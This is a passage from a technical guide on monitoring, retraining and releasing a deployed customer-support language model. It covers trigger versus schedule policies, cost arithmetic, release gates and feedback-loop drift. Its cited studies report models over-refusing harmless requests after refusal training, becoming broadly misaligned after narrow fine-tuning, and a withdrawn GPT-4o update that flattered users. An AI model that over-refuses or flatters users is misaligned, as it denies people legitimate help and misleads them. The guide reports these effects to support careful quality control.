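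| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule beat the error threshold by 8.6 points under abrupt change and by 9.8 under gradual change. When the data switched back and forth every 1,000 predictions, the threshold did 4.1 points better because it tended to trigger a retrain soon after a switch, but that difference was not statistically significant.

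The threshold did worse than the schedule because it used up too many of its limited retrains early. On average, 66% to 77% of its retrains came before the change, in response to random variation. When retraining was fast, it triggered an average of 11.7 retrains before the change and had none left afterwards. The schedule always had about half of its retrains left for after the change.

This is stronger evidence against a badly set trigger than against triggers in general. The classifier's normal error rate was 23.8%, and the threshold was 27%. Over 200 predictions, the error rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points from chance alone, so the threshold was only about one standard deviation above normal, and the policy checked the error rate against it after every prediction. Shewhart's limit of three standard deviations would have been about 33%. A model that never retrained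 was wrong about half the time after an abrupt change, so the higher limit would still have detected the change. Dasari tuned the threshold, aiming for at most one false alarm before the change, but the result varied with the random seed. With a limit of five retrains, the same setting used all five before the change with two seeds and all five after it with a third.

The threshold worked better when retraining was slower. When a retrain took 520 predictions instead of 11, accuracy after an abrupt change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, slightly above the schedule's average. The simulation allowed only one retrain at a time, so while a retrain triggered by a false alarm was running, further false alarms couldn't start another. This left more of the budget for when the change came. A company can get the same protection by setting a minimum wait between retrains.

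ADWIN usually retrained too little. But Dasari also considered a set of card payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent, and rejected it for the main tests. On that set, ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. Dasari attributes this to the rarity of fraud, which made the errors very uneven. Bad replies from a healthy support assistant are even rarer, so ADWIN could raise false alarms there too.

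In a second set of runs, the classifier also updated itself slightly after every prediction. The choice of policy then made no practical difference, because these small updates had already adapted the model by the time a full retrain could start. On the synthetic data, all three policies reached about 77% accuracy after the change, and so did a model that never had a full retrain. None of the 54 comparisons met Dasari's criterion for practical importance, which required a difference of more than 2 points, whereas 44 of 54 met it when the models were frozen.

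A support assistant would be hard to run this way. The classifier received the right answer to every case immediately, whereas the overseer rates at most a few thousand of the day's 100,000 replies and gets some of those ratings wrong. Each small update would also produce a new worker that had not passed the release gate.

### Experiments in which triggers won

Two older experiments favour triggers. In one, Nigenda and colleagues simulated a model that fits a straight line to predict a number from a single input. The true line moved after every 100 examples, on average further from where it began. One system retrained at regular intervals, and the other retrained when its error over the last 100 examples passed a threshold. For the same number of retrains, the system with the threshold had clearly smaller errors.

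These conditions are nearly ideal for a trigger. The right answers lay exactly on the line, and a retrain immediately reproduced the new line perfectly. The model therefore made errors only if the line had moved since the last retrain. The trigger could still fire for a change too small to matter, but not because of noise.

Kasundra, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Monitoring and Retraining Language Models in Real-World Applications*, used real data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to assign up to 35 labels to legal documents at Thomson Reuters, and then replayed the documents of 2019 and 2020 as if the model were in service. Each week they scored it on the last four weeks of documents. They retrained when the score had been at least 5% below its original level four times in a row, or else every six months. The two approaches met in four pairs of runs,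 which differed in how the researchers divided and combined the training data:

| Training data | Score with trigger | Score with schedule | Retrains, trigger and schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed by date, new only | 76.6 | 74.4 | 11 and 3 |
| Mixed by date, new and some old | 75.4 | 72.4 | 9 and 3 |
| In date order, new only | 71.4 | 70.4 | 3 and 3 |
| In date order, new and some old | 72.8 | 69.6 | 3 and 3 |

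The trigger did better in every pair, but in the first two it used at least three times as many retrains as the schedule, and a schedule with 11 retrains might have done as well. The last two pairs are a fairer comparison, and the trigger did better by 1.0 and 3.2 points in those. That is a modest gain from one dataset, in which the documents changed quickly after the model went into service. Kasundra and colleagues suggest that the six-month interval was too long for this dataset.

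The disagreement with Dasari's results is smaller than it looks:

| | Dasari | Nigenda and colleagues | Kasundra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 5, 10 or 20 retrains | No limit, but each retrain counts as a cost | No limit |
| Errors without any change | About 24% | None | Substantial |
| Trigger | One average above a fixed threshold | One average above a threshold, at many settings | Four low scores in a row |
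| Duration of a retrain | 11 to 520 predictions in the main runs | None | Hours |

A false alarm does the most harm when retrains are limited and the trigger reacts to noise. Kasundra and colleagues' trigger required four low scores, which filters out some noise, though less than it seems because the four-week windows overlap. A false alarm wasted only some computing time for them.

In the running example, retraining after alarms costs less than half as much as retraining on a schedule, provided false alarms are rare. The square-root formula for the interval between checks also works for scheduled retrains, with $20,000 in place of the cost of a check. It gives an interval of 60 days and a total cost of about $670 a day, half for retrains and half for faults that persist until the next one. With 2,500 judge ratings a day and a retrain after every alarm, the company would pay about $300 a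 day: $222 for necessary retrains, $25 for ratings, $16 for undetected faults and $36 for retrains after false alarms. (Both totals leave out the damage during the week of retraining.) But if each daily check had a 2% chance of a false alarm, there would be one every 50 days instead of every year and a half, and if nobody checked the alarms before retraining, the trigger would cost as much as the schedule.

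Scheduled retraining doesn't depend on the judge, an advantage this sum leaves out. If the judge cannot recognise a fault, it never triggers a retrain, but a scheduled retrain on current policy may repair the fault even if nobody has noticed it. Dasari suggests combining a regular schedule with extra retrains after alarms, but did not test this.

### When a retrain takes longer than the interval

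If a company can run only one retrain at a time, the duration of each retrain limits how many it can complete. In Dasari's runs with 20 scheduled retrains, one was due every 500 predictions. When each retrain lasted 520 predictions, the next came due while the last was still in progress. The system therefore skipped every second retrain, leaving about 10 of the 20.

The same could happen to the support assistant if retraining became much cheaper. At $200 per retrain, the formula would give a best interval of six days, but a retrain takes seven. A company that scheduled a retrain every six days would miss every second date because the previous retrain would still be running, so it would retrain every 12 days. With a seven-day interval, it would miss none.

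The lost retrains did little harm in most of Dasari's runs. Going from the shortest to the longest delay in the main runs cost the schedule less than 1 point of accuracy under abrupt and gradual change, probably because a few retrains after a single change are enough. Under recurring change it lost 4.9 points, since the old model stayed in service for half of each 1,000-prediction phase. ADWIN, which fired rarely to begin with, used only 23% of its budget at the longer delay. (Long delays can also lead an overseer to correct the same fault twice.)

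### What the small models leave open

Most of these results come from models far smaller than a support assistant. Dasari used a linear classifier, and Nigenda and colleagues used a line with two parameters. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis used random forests, which combine many decision trees. Regol and colleagues also used mostly decision trees, but for the animal photographs they added a final layer to large image models. The only language model was RoBERTa, which chose labels from a fixed list and did not write text.

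The budget and delay calculations are the same for any kind of model, but the size of the benefit depends on the kind. A small classifier usually recovers most of its accuracy when it is retrained on current data, and its new error rate is easy to measure. Nobody in these studies retrained a model that writes replies, relied on a judge's flawed ratings to decide when to retrain, or had a candidate fail its release tests after the company had paid for it. If a retrain has only a 50% chance of repairing the fault, the break-even point in the running example moves from 20 days of service to 40, just as it does when half the alarms are false.

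None of the studies compared retraining with a change to the prompt either. A linear classifier has no prompt, so the only choice was to retrain or wait. With a language model, a company can add the new refund policy to the prompt in an afternoon, then test the new prompt on the failures from the last check and on a sample of good replies to make sure nothing else has become worse. If the change removes 90% of the extra bad replies, the remaining ones cost $100 a day, and a retrain would take 200 days to pay for itself.

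## Retraining on what the checks found, and releasing the result

A flag records that a rater disliked a reply, but not what the worker should have written instead. To retrain the worker, the overseer has to add that information, and how it does so affects what the worker learns.

### Three ways to use a flag

Suppose a shop has cut its return period from 60 days to 30, and the worker still tells a customer that she has 60. The overseer can use this reply in three ways:

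- In *supervised fine-tuning*, someone writes the correct reply, and training makes the worker more likely to produce that text in answer to that question.
- In *preference training*, a rater compares two replies to the question, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.
- In *reinforcement learning*, the worker writes many new replies, a rater scores each of them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. These scores are the rewards.

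Supervised fine-tuning takes the most work per example, because someone who knows the current policy has to write a good reply. Comparing two replies is quicker, but if both follow the old policy, choosing between them teaches the model nothing about the new one. Reinforcement learning needs no written replies, but it needs many ratings. Rating eight replies to each of 10,000 questions would cost $160,000 by hand and $800 with a model judge, so the rewards usually come from a model judge or from users' reactions, as in Cursor's five-hour loop for its coding assistant.

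In supervised fine-tuning, the overseer's taste reaches the worker only through the texts in the training set. Rewards can push the worker towards any kind of reply that scores well, including kinds that nobody would have written down. To limit this, the usual method penalises the worker for moving away from its old behaviour. At the optimum of this training,

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

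where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the old worker answers a certain question directly 90% of the time and refers the customer to a human agent 10% of the time. The judge scores referrals slightly higher, by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If β is 0.1, the share of referrals rises to 23%. If β is 0.02, it rises to 94%, so a slight preference of the judge becomes the worker's standard behaviour. Direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, aims for the same optimum but infers the scores from comparisons. With a small β, it can therefore push harder than reinforcement learning with a large one.

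Retraining can raise one score while lowering another, as it did with Airbnb's support system. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on pairs of replies in which a support agent had called one better or significantly better than the other. Its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the overlap between its citations and those that people chose fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only pairs in which the agent had also adopted a reply, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation overlap 0.137, both better than before training. Adopting a reply is a stricter test than preferring it to an alternative, because the agent is going to send it to a customer. The helpfulness score came partly from a model trained on human preferences, so it may have overstated the gain from training on preferences alone.

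### False flags and needless caution

In the running example, three in four of the judge's flags on a healthy worker's replies are false. After a refund fault that the judge can recognise, it raises 8,000 flags a day, but only 1,600 of them, or one in five, come from the fault. Another 1,600 are on bad replies of the kinds a healthy worker also writes, and the remaining 4,800 are on good replies.

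NVIDIA's team found a similar proportion in practice. A judge flagged 140 queries as having gone to the wrong module, but only 32 of them really had, so 77% of the flags were false. (Shukla and colleagues give 77% as the rate at which the judge accurately detected routing errors, which their own counts don't support.)

If an automatic pipeline replaced every flagged reply with something safe, such as an offer to fetch a human agent, most of the new examples would teach the worker to avoid questions it had answered well. Training of this kind also makes a model avoid similar questions. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. The models then refused over 20% of harmless requests that only sounded harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". Training a model to refuse one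 request raises the probability that it will refuse another, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model processes the two. Lu and colleagues found that this similarity was very high between harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes, and that ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed it. For a while during training, one model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a plain question about hurricanes.

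All 1,000 of those refusals were appropriate. A training set built from unchecked flags would also contain refusals of good questions, so it would probably make the worker even more cautious.

The wording of the corrections matters too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 responses to harmful requests, and changed only how those responses were put together. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

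| Responses in the training set | Harmless look-alikes answered | Harmful requests answered, two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason, then a stock refusal | 60% | 2% and 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason that names the request | 80% | 4% and 5% |

Kim and Kim conclude that a stock refusal makes the model rely on superficial features of the request. Along with the improvement, the model also answered slightly more harmful requests. With Mistral-7B, the share it answered rose from at most 1% to between 6% and 8%. This trade-off is probably worthwhile for a support assistant, where most false refusals concern harmless questions. Each correction should mention the customer's problem and the rule that applies to it, and should not open with the same apology every time.

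Even the correctly flagged replies differ from typical traffic. Refund questions are 5% of what customers ask, but they account for at least half of the bad replies the judge catches after the fault. A worker trained only on those replies would see far too many refund questions and almost no examples of ordinary good service.

### Side effects of narrow fine-tuning

Training a model on correct examples can still make it worse at something else. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, although training on harmful material weakened it more. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety. The corrections for a single fault could easily include that many examples.

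Broader comparisons found milder and less regular effects. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. After each of five passes through the data, they asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety generally fell in the first two passes and then recovered. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as before, the smallest was less safe, and the fourth, which had started out rather unsafe, was safer. A team that stops training early to change the model as little as possible might therefore stop when the model is least safe.

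Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained three small models on medical, legal and financial material in 216 runs. After ordinary fine-tuning, the safety-aligned models complied with harmful requests 3.3 percentage points more often on average. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B on medical material. That model also lost about 6 points on a test of common misconceptions after medical and financial training, while Llama 3.2 1B gained about 2 after legal and financial training. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning made one family of models safer and three others less safe. Nobody can predict from these results how retraining will change a particular worker, so the company has to measure the effect each time.

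Training a model on bad examples can make it behave worse on unrelated subjects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that deliberately training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect, known as *emergent misalignment*, as broad but uneven. It also reports that fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activity in similar directions for the training questions and for unrelated test questions, which may help explain the spread. A few mistakes in a set of refund corrections would be a much milder case, but these findings are another reason to check the corrections.

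### Checking, mixing and limiting the update

The most reliable way to remove false flags is to have people check the flagged replies. To collect 1,000 confirmed bad replies after the fault, the judge would rate about 31,000 replies for $310, and people would rate the 2,500 it flagged for $5,000. Without the judge, people would have to rate 25,000 random replies for $50,000. Writing the 1,000 correct answers would cost another $5,000 if each takes ten minutes at $30 an hour. With the judge, the whole set would cost about half as much as the retrain.

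Most teams mix the corrections with ordinary data so that the worker keeps its other abilities. Airbnb trained its reply-writing model on equal parts of old and new examples. In document search, mixing old and new data gave 8% better precision on old cases than new data alone, and 4% better even on recent ones. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), on a model that operates computer screens, describes mixing general conversation and reasoning into the specialised data in each training cycle.

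The support assistant has plenty of ordinary data, because the judge's passes are much more reliable than its flags. Only about 0.4% of the replies it passes from a healthy worker are bad. But if nobody has given the judge the new refund policy, it also passes replies that follow the old one. About two in five of the refund replies it passes would then teach the mistake that the retrain should remove, so the company should leave any refund replies that no person has checked out of the training data.

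Mixing safety examples into the training data can make a model less safe. In Paramkusham's tests, it raised compliance with harmful requests by 9.6 points on average and by up to 45 in single cases. This may be partly because the added examples were the preferred answers from a general collection of conversations, and not all of them were refusals.

A third remedy is to limit the size of the update. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small add-on. In Paramkusham's runs, the add-on was less than half a percent of the model's parameters. Yet Paramkusham, Vishnubhotla and colleagues, and *RefusalGuard* all measured side effects with this method, so training few parameters does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. The penalty β limits the change in behaviour directly, but only on the questions used in training. LoRA's more dependable advantage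 is that engineers can detach the add-on to restore the old model immediately.

### Measured gains at Stanford and Airbnb

A program that recognises impossible outputs can flag errors much more accurately than the judge. The 2019 Stanford DAWN blog post *Model Assertions as a Tool for Quality Assurance and Improving ML Models* describes such programs. In traffic camera video, for example, a car can't vanish for one frame and reappear in the next. The team could send the faulty frames to people for relabelling, or use a simple rule to fill in the missing car from the frames on either side, and then retrain the model on the corrected labels.

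In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) examined 50 flags from each of six assertions, which are rules for spotting likely errors, and found that 88% to 100% pointed to real errors. They then retrained a vehicle detector on 750 flagged frames and 250 random ones, using the rule's corrections and no new human labels. The detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding objects, rose from 34.4 to 49.9. The detector had been trained on still photographs, so some of the gain may have come from training on this camera's pictures. The same approach raised the accuracy of a heart-rhythm classifier only from 70.7% to 72.1%.

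When people supplied the labels, using assertions to help choose frames took 40% fewer labels to reach a set accuracy than choosing frames at random. The selection method favoured the kinds of error that retraining had been reducing, but spread a quarter of each round's labelling budget evenly across all the assertions. A support team could similarly write a rule that flags any reply with the wrong return period, and reserve part of its budget for rarer complaints.

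Airbnb's pilot compared annotation by support agents during their normal work with the company's earlier practice of annotating stored cases separately:

| Measure | Before retraining | Separate annotation | Annotation during work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents among the top eight | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation overlap | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
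| Response correctness | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

For most of these measures, more than half of the improvement came from retraining on either kind of annotation. The test cases came from the live annotations, which probably favoured the models trained on the same kind. In direct comparisons, people preferred the retrained system's reply 60% of the time and the old system's 33%. Agents also adopted its replies 4.5% more often.

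Timing mattered only for annotations of missing documents. Agents who made these during the conversation agreed with reviewers 76.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% for those who made them afterwards. Preferences and relevance ratings were about as reliable either way, so agents can leave those until the customer has an answer.

### The release gate

A candidate that has learned the new policy may have lost something else, so the gate has to test more than the fault. A thorough gate has four parts:

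1. *Fixed tests* put the same questions to every candidate, with separate scores for ordinary questions, past failures, unsafe requests and their harmless look-alikes.
2. *Fresh tests* use recent questions that nobody has used for training or for choosing between candidates.
3. *A live comparison* gives the candidate a small part of the traffic while the old worker handles the rest.
4. *A way back* lets the company restore the old worker at once.

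NVIDIA's new router shows why the fixed tests need separate scores for corrected errors. The team combined 729 original examples with the 32 corrected errors and had 685 left after removing duplicates. A random 40% of these would make a test set of 274 examples with about 13 corrected errors, so a router could fail all 13 and still score 95%. The old router and its much smaller replacement both scored 96%. The replacement is therefore as accurate overall and much cheaper to run, but this score can't show whether it makes fewer of the errors users complained about. The test of another component, which rephrases users' queries, had a different weakness. A large model had expanded four real errors into 5,000 artificial examples, and the test questions came from the same 5,000.

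The tests can be wrong. Paramkusham's program for counting refusals at first missed those with a curly apostrophe, as in "I can’t", which inflated Llama 3.2 1B's apparent compliance with harmful requests several-fold. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that some models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions answered unsafe questions with a single letter or word, and that an automatic safety judge rated many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Someone should read a sample of the outputs before acting on a surprising score. Fixed tests also lose their value if a company keeps retraining until some candidate passes, which is one reason to add new tests.

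The company can run the candidate on copies of live questions before any customer sees its replies. It might then send the candidate 5% of the traffic, or 5,000 questions a day. If an unnoticed error made half of the candidate's replies bad, 2,500 bad replies would go out in a day, compared with 50,000 if the candidate handled all the traffic.

Showing that the candidate is better takes more ratings than an ordinary check, because both workers' results vary by chance. Suppose the old worker still gives 4% bad replies and the candidate is back to 2%. If people rate 500 replies from each, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will detect the improvement only about 58% of the time. Rating 1,000 from each raises that to about 84%, at a total cost of $4,000. The judge can't simply replace the human raters, because its error rates may differ between the two workers.

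Shukla and colleagues recommend releasing updates to small groups first and defining the rollback procedure in advance. To be able to roll back, engineers need to store the old worker together with its prompt, documents and trigger settings, since a new prompt may not suit the old model. They should also decide before the release which result will make them roll back. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of releasing it, after finding that it flattered users. If the support assistant's new version fails, rolling back leaves the refund fault in place for longer, but the company already knows that the fault costs $1,000 a day.

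### Who approves a release

An automatic gate can put a candidate into service without human approval, as AgentTune's did after six test cases. Human approval costs little compared with a retrain. The support assistant needs about four retrains a year. Each costs $20,000, and a full day of an expert's time adds $240, or about 1%. Waiting for approval costs more, at $1,000 a day while the fault lasts, so the reviewer should check the training data and the test plan while the retrain is running.

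A system can also require human approval to put a model into service but not to take it out. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, describes such a monitoring framework, GOVLLM. A model first goes through a set of tests, and a person must approve it before it enters production. Judges then keep scoring its outputs on criteria such as transparency and data privacy. If the score drops below a threshold, the system quarantines the model until a new evaluation has found the problem. Each criterion also has its own minimum, so good marks for clarity can't make up for leaking personal data. When the judges disagree strongly, the system refers the case to a person.

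The design is sensible, but the judges in Dussert's tests were too weak for it. Four small models answered yes-or-no questions about 49 example cases, and their agreement with the answer key ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%, below the 70% that Dussert treats as reliable. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. With judges this weak, the system could easily quarantine a healthy model or leave a faulty one in service. If no other version of the support assistant could take over, a false quarantine would be very expensive because people would have to answer all the questions. The system should switch to an earlier version when it quarantines the current one.

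The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to approve the rules for retraining in advance. Congress authorised *predetermined change control plans* for medical devices in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on plans for AI-based devices in December 2024. Such a plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol that covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of updates
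- an assessment of the benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorised the device together with its plan, the manufacturer can release changes that follow the plan without applying again each time. A candidate that misses a pass mark stays out of service, and a change outside the plan may need a new application.

A similar internal plan for the support assistant might allow retraining on human-checked corrections, as long as ordinary replies made up at least half of the training set. It could require a candidate to lose no more than one point on any fixed test and to run on 5% of the traffic for two days. Management would approve the plan once, and staff could then release any candidate that met its conditions.

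A procedure approved in advance can still produce an unsafe model. Paramkusham repeated each run with three random seeds and found that the models' losses on held-out data were almost identical, but their compliance with harmful requests varied much more. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, argues that estimating a fine-tuned model's safety requires several rounds of training and evaluation. A plan of this kind therefore needs results from repeated trial runs before approval and tests of each candidate model afterwards.

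The EU AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems. Under Article 43, a system that has been substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the first assessment. That wording fits a continuously learning worker better than one that stays fixed between retrains, but the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes the provider planned in the first assessment.

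Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, following a written plan. Providers have to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and use it to evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements. The article does not specify how many outputs to check, how to rate them or what should trigger a retrain, so providers have to choose these themselves.

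An ordinary shop's support assistant would usually not count as high-risk. For systems that do, the duties have been postponed. The postponement was still awaiting formal adoption when Dussert wrote in May 2026, but it entered into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

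## How the loop drifts

A loop can get worse even if the worker never learns to exploit its raters. Repeated corrections can amplify random variation, and a deployed worker can change the questions that customers ask. The judge and the human raters change too, and their ratings may look normal while the replies deteriorate.

### Correcting too much

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated overcorrection with an experiment in which someone drops marbles through a funnel at a target on a sheet of paper and may move the funnel between drops. According to the Deming Institute, he used "tampering" to mean changing a process without first studying why its results vary. Quality America's *Tampering Effects and Diagnosis* quotes his rules for the experiment, including a sensible-sounding one that says to measure how far the last marble landed from the target and move the funnel that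 distance in the opposite direction.

In one dimension, let a_k be the funnel's position at drop k, e_k the random error of that drop, and z_k the marble's distance from the target. The errors are independent and have variance σ². Then

z_k = a_k + e_k, so the new position is a_k − z_k = −e_k

z_{k+1} = e_{k+1} − e_k, which has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ²

A fixed funnel aimed at the target would give a variance of σ². The rule doubles it, because each correction passes the last drop's random error on to the next drop.

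Suppose the support assistant should refer 10% of customers to a human agent, and a setting controls how readily it does so. The true share is exactly 10%, but a weekly check of 500 replies measures it with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If the company corrects the setting by the full measured deviation from 10% every week, the true share starts to vary, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Retraining after a false alarm is a similar mistake, because it changes a model that was working properly to fix a problem that existed only in one batch.

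Shraim (2018), in *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, had students launch a ball from a catapult. The control limits were 11.1 inches apart when the students left the settings alone and 28.1 inches apart when they adjusted the catapult to hit a target. Deming's rule, which doubles the variance, would have widened the limits by only about 40%.

Adjustment does help when errors persist from one reading to the next. In manufacturing experiments reported by Hardt (2008) in *Cycle To Cycle Control*, feedback cut the variance by 77% in injection moulding, where heat probably carries over from one part to the next, but raised it by 67% in metal bending, where the errors were close to independent. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, points out that continuous industries have used active control with excellent results for decades. A company that isn't sure whether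 its errors persist can correct only part of each deviation. With independent errors, correcting a fraction K gives a variance of 2σ²/(2 − K), so correcting half of each deviation raises the variance by a third, while correcting all of it doubles the variance.

Delay makes overcorrection worse. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare analyse a motor whose sensor reports its position one step late. By the same equation, if the support assistant's referral share were 6 points too high and every full correction arrived one check late, the deviations at successive checks would be 6, 6, 0, −6, −6, 0 and then 6 again, leaving out random error. This cycle would repeat indefinitely. Correcting a quarter of the deviation each time would remove the deviation without overshooting. If the company adjusted the setting daily and each change arrived seven days late, correcting more than about a fifth of the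 deviation would make the swings grow.

During a seven-day retrain, the checks keep finding the fault that the retrain is meant to repair, so the company should not start a second correction based on the old worker's replies. Two different repairs can also add up to an overcorrection. If engineers change the prompt to reduce referrals and also retrain the worker on examples from before that change, they need to remove the prompt change when the new worker goes into service, or test the two together.

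### When the worker changes its own data

A deployed model can change the data it will later learn from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because its model predicts that the applicant may default. The higher rate makes default more likely.

A support assistant can make its own faults harder to see. Suppose the refund fault leads half the customers with refund questions to phone instead. The assistant then gives about 1,000 fewer bad replies a day, and its share of bad replies falls from 4% to about 3%, although no reply has improved. The next training set also contains fewer refund questions. To notice this, the company has to track the number of questions on each topic as well as the ratings.

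Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining settles down. They assume that each retrain fits the model perfectly to the data that its predecessor produced. The result depends on three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The measure of the shift is the smallest average distance by which the cases would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one.
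- The *smoothness* constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss, the error that training minimises, can change as the parameters or the data change.
- The *strong convexity* constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply the error must rise on either side of the best parameters.

If two models differ by some distance, their retrained successors differ by at most εβ/γ times that distance. Retraining therefore settles on a single model if

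ε < γ/β

For example, an assistant might tell customers how many minutes they will wait for a human agent. If it announced a wait of zero minutes, the real wait would be 20 minutes. Each announced minute makes some customers hang up, which shortens the real wait by ε minutes. An announcement of θ minutes therefore produces a wait of y = 20 − εθ, and each new release announces the wait that the last one produced. The loss is (y − θ)². Its slope with respect to θ is 2(θ − y), which changes by 2 for each minute of change in θ or y, so β and γ are both 2 and the limit on ε is 1.

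| ε | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 | Release 5 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 12.5 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 2 | 18.2 | 3.6 | 16.7 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | never |

With ε at 0.9 the announcements do settle, but customers would get wildly wrong ones for many releases.

A *stable* model, one that retraining no longer changes, isn't necessarily the best one. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a biased coin, and the prediction itself affects the bias. For one choice of numbers, a model that doesn't account for this effect gives its evidence a weight of 0.20. Repeated retraining settles at 0.25, but the error is lowest at 0.33, because a more extreme prediction makes the coin more predictable. Retraining doesn't reach 0.33 because each round fits only the data already produced. Similarly, if customers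 with hard questions leave, retraining could settle on a support assistant that answers easy questions well. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and best models are close together when ε is small relative to γ, provided the loss isn't too sensitive to changes in the data.

Later work changes several assumptions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes the data respond to the model's predictions instead of its parameters, which suits a support assistant better because customers see only its replies. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that retraining on data from the last two models, not just the latest, guarantees convergence for models with up to about 15% more influence on the data, by the paper's own measure of influence. With a finite training set, each retrain also adds random error. *Conformal Prediction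 at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) reduces this error by letting the model settle over the first few rounds and averaging the models from later rounds.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reaches stability without any assumption about how the data respond to the model. Its method is to retrain and then choose at random among all the models so far, but a support company that did this would keep using its old models, including their faults. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the standard theory also assumes people have no memory, so that the same model always gets the same response, whatever came before it. But a customer who gave up on the assistant in March may not return after the repair in April.

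Large language models don't have strongly convex losses, so the condition guarantees nothing for them. It is still useful as a warning that retraining may not settle if users react strongly to each release.

### Training on the worker's own replies

The deployed model's own past replies are the easiest source of ordinary training examples. If they replace the original data, each new model inherits the previous model's random errors and adds its own.

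Suppose training only had to learn one number, such as the average length of a reply, from n examples whose lengths have variance σ². The first estimate has a variance of σ²/n. If each later worker learns only from n replies by the one before, every round adds another σ²/n, and after 12 rounds the variance is 12σ²/n. If the company instead keeps all the earlier data and adds n new replies each time, the new error at round t is diluted by a factor of t, and the variance is

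(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

This never exceeds 1.65σ²/n, however many rounds follow.

Rare material disappears first. If one reply in 10,000 deals with a particular customs form, a training set of 5,000 random replies has a 61% chance of containing none.

Experiments with real models are consistent with this. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a small language model deteriorated when they repeatedly fine-tuned it on text generated by its previous version, but only slightly when they kept 10% of the original data in each round. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models got steadily worse when generated data replaced the original data, but not when it was added to the original data.

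The support assistant is in a better position than these models, because its questions keep coming from real customers and raters remove some of the bad replies. But removing bad replies doesn't restore variety. The company should include the same human-written replies in every training set and record which of the other replies came from a worker.

### A baseline that moves with each release

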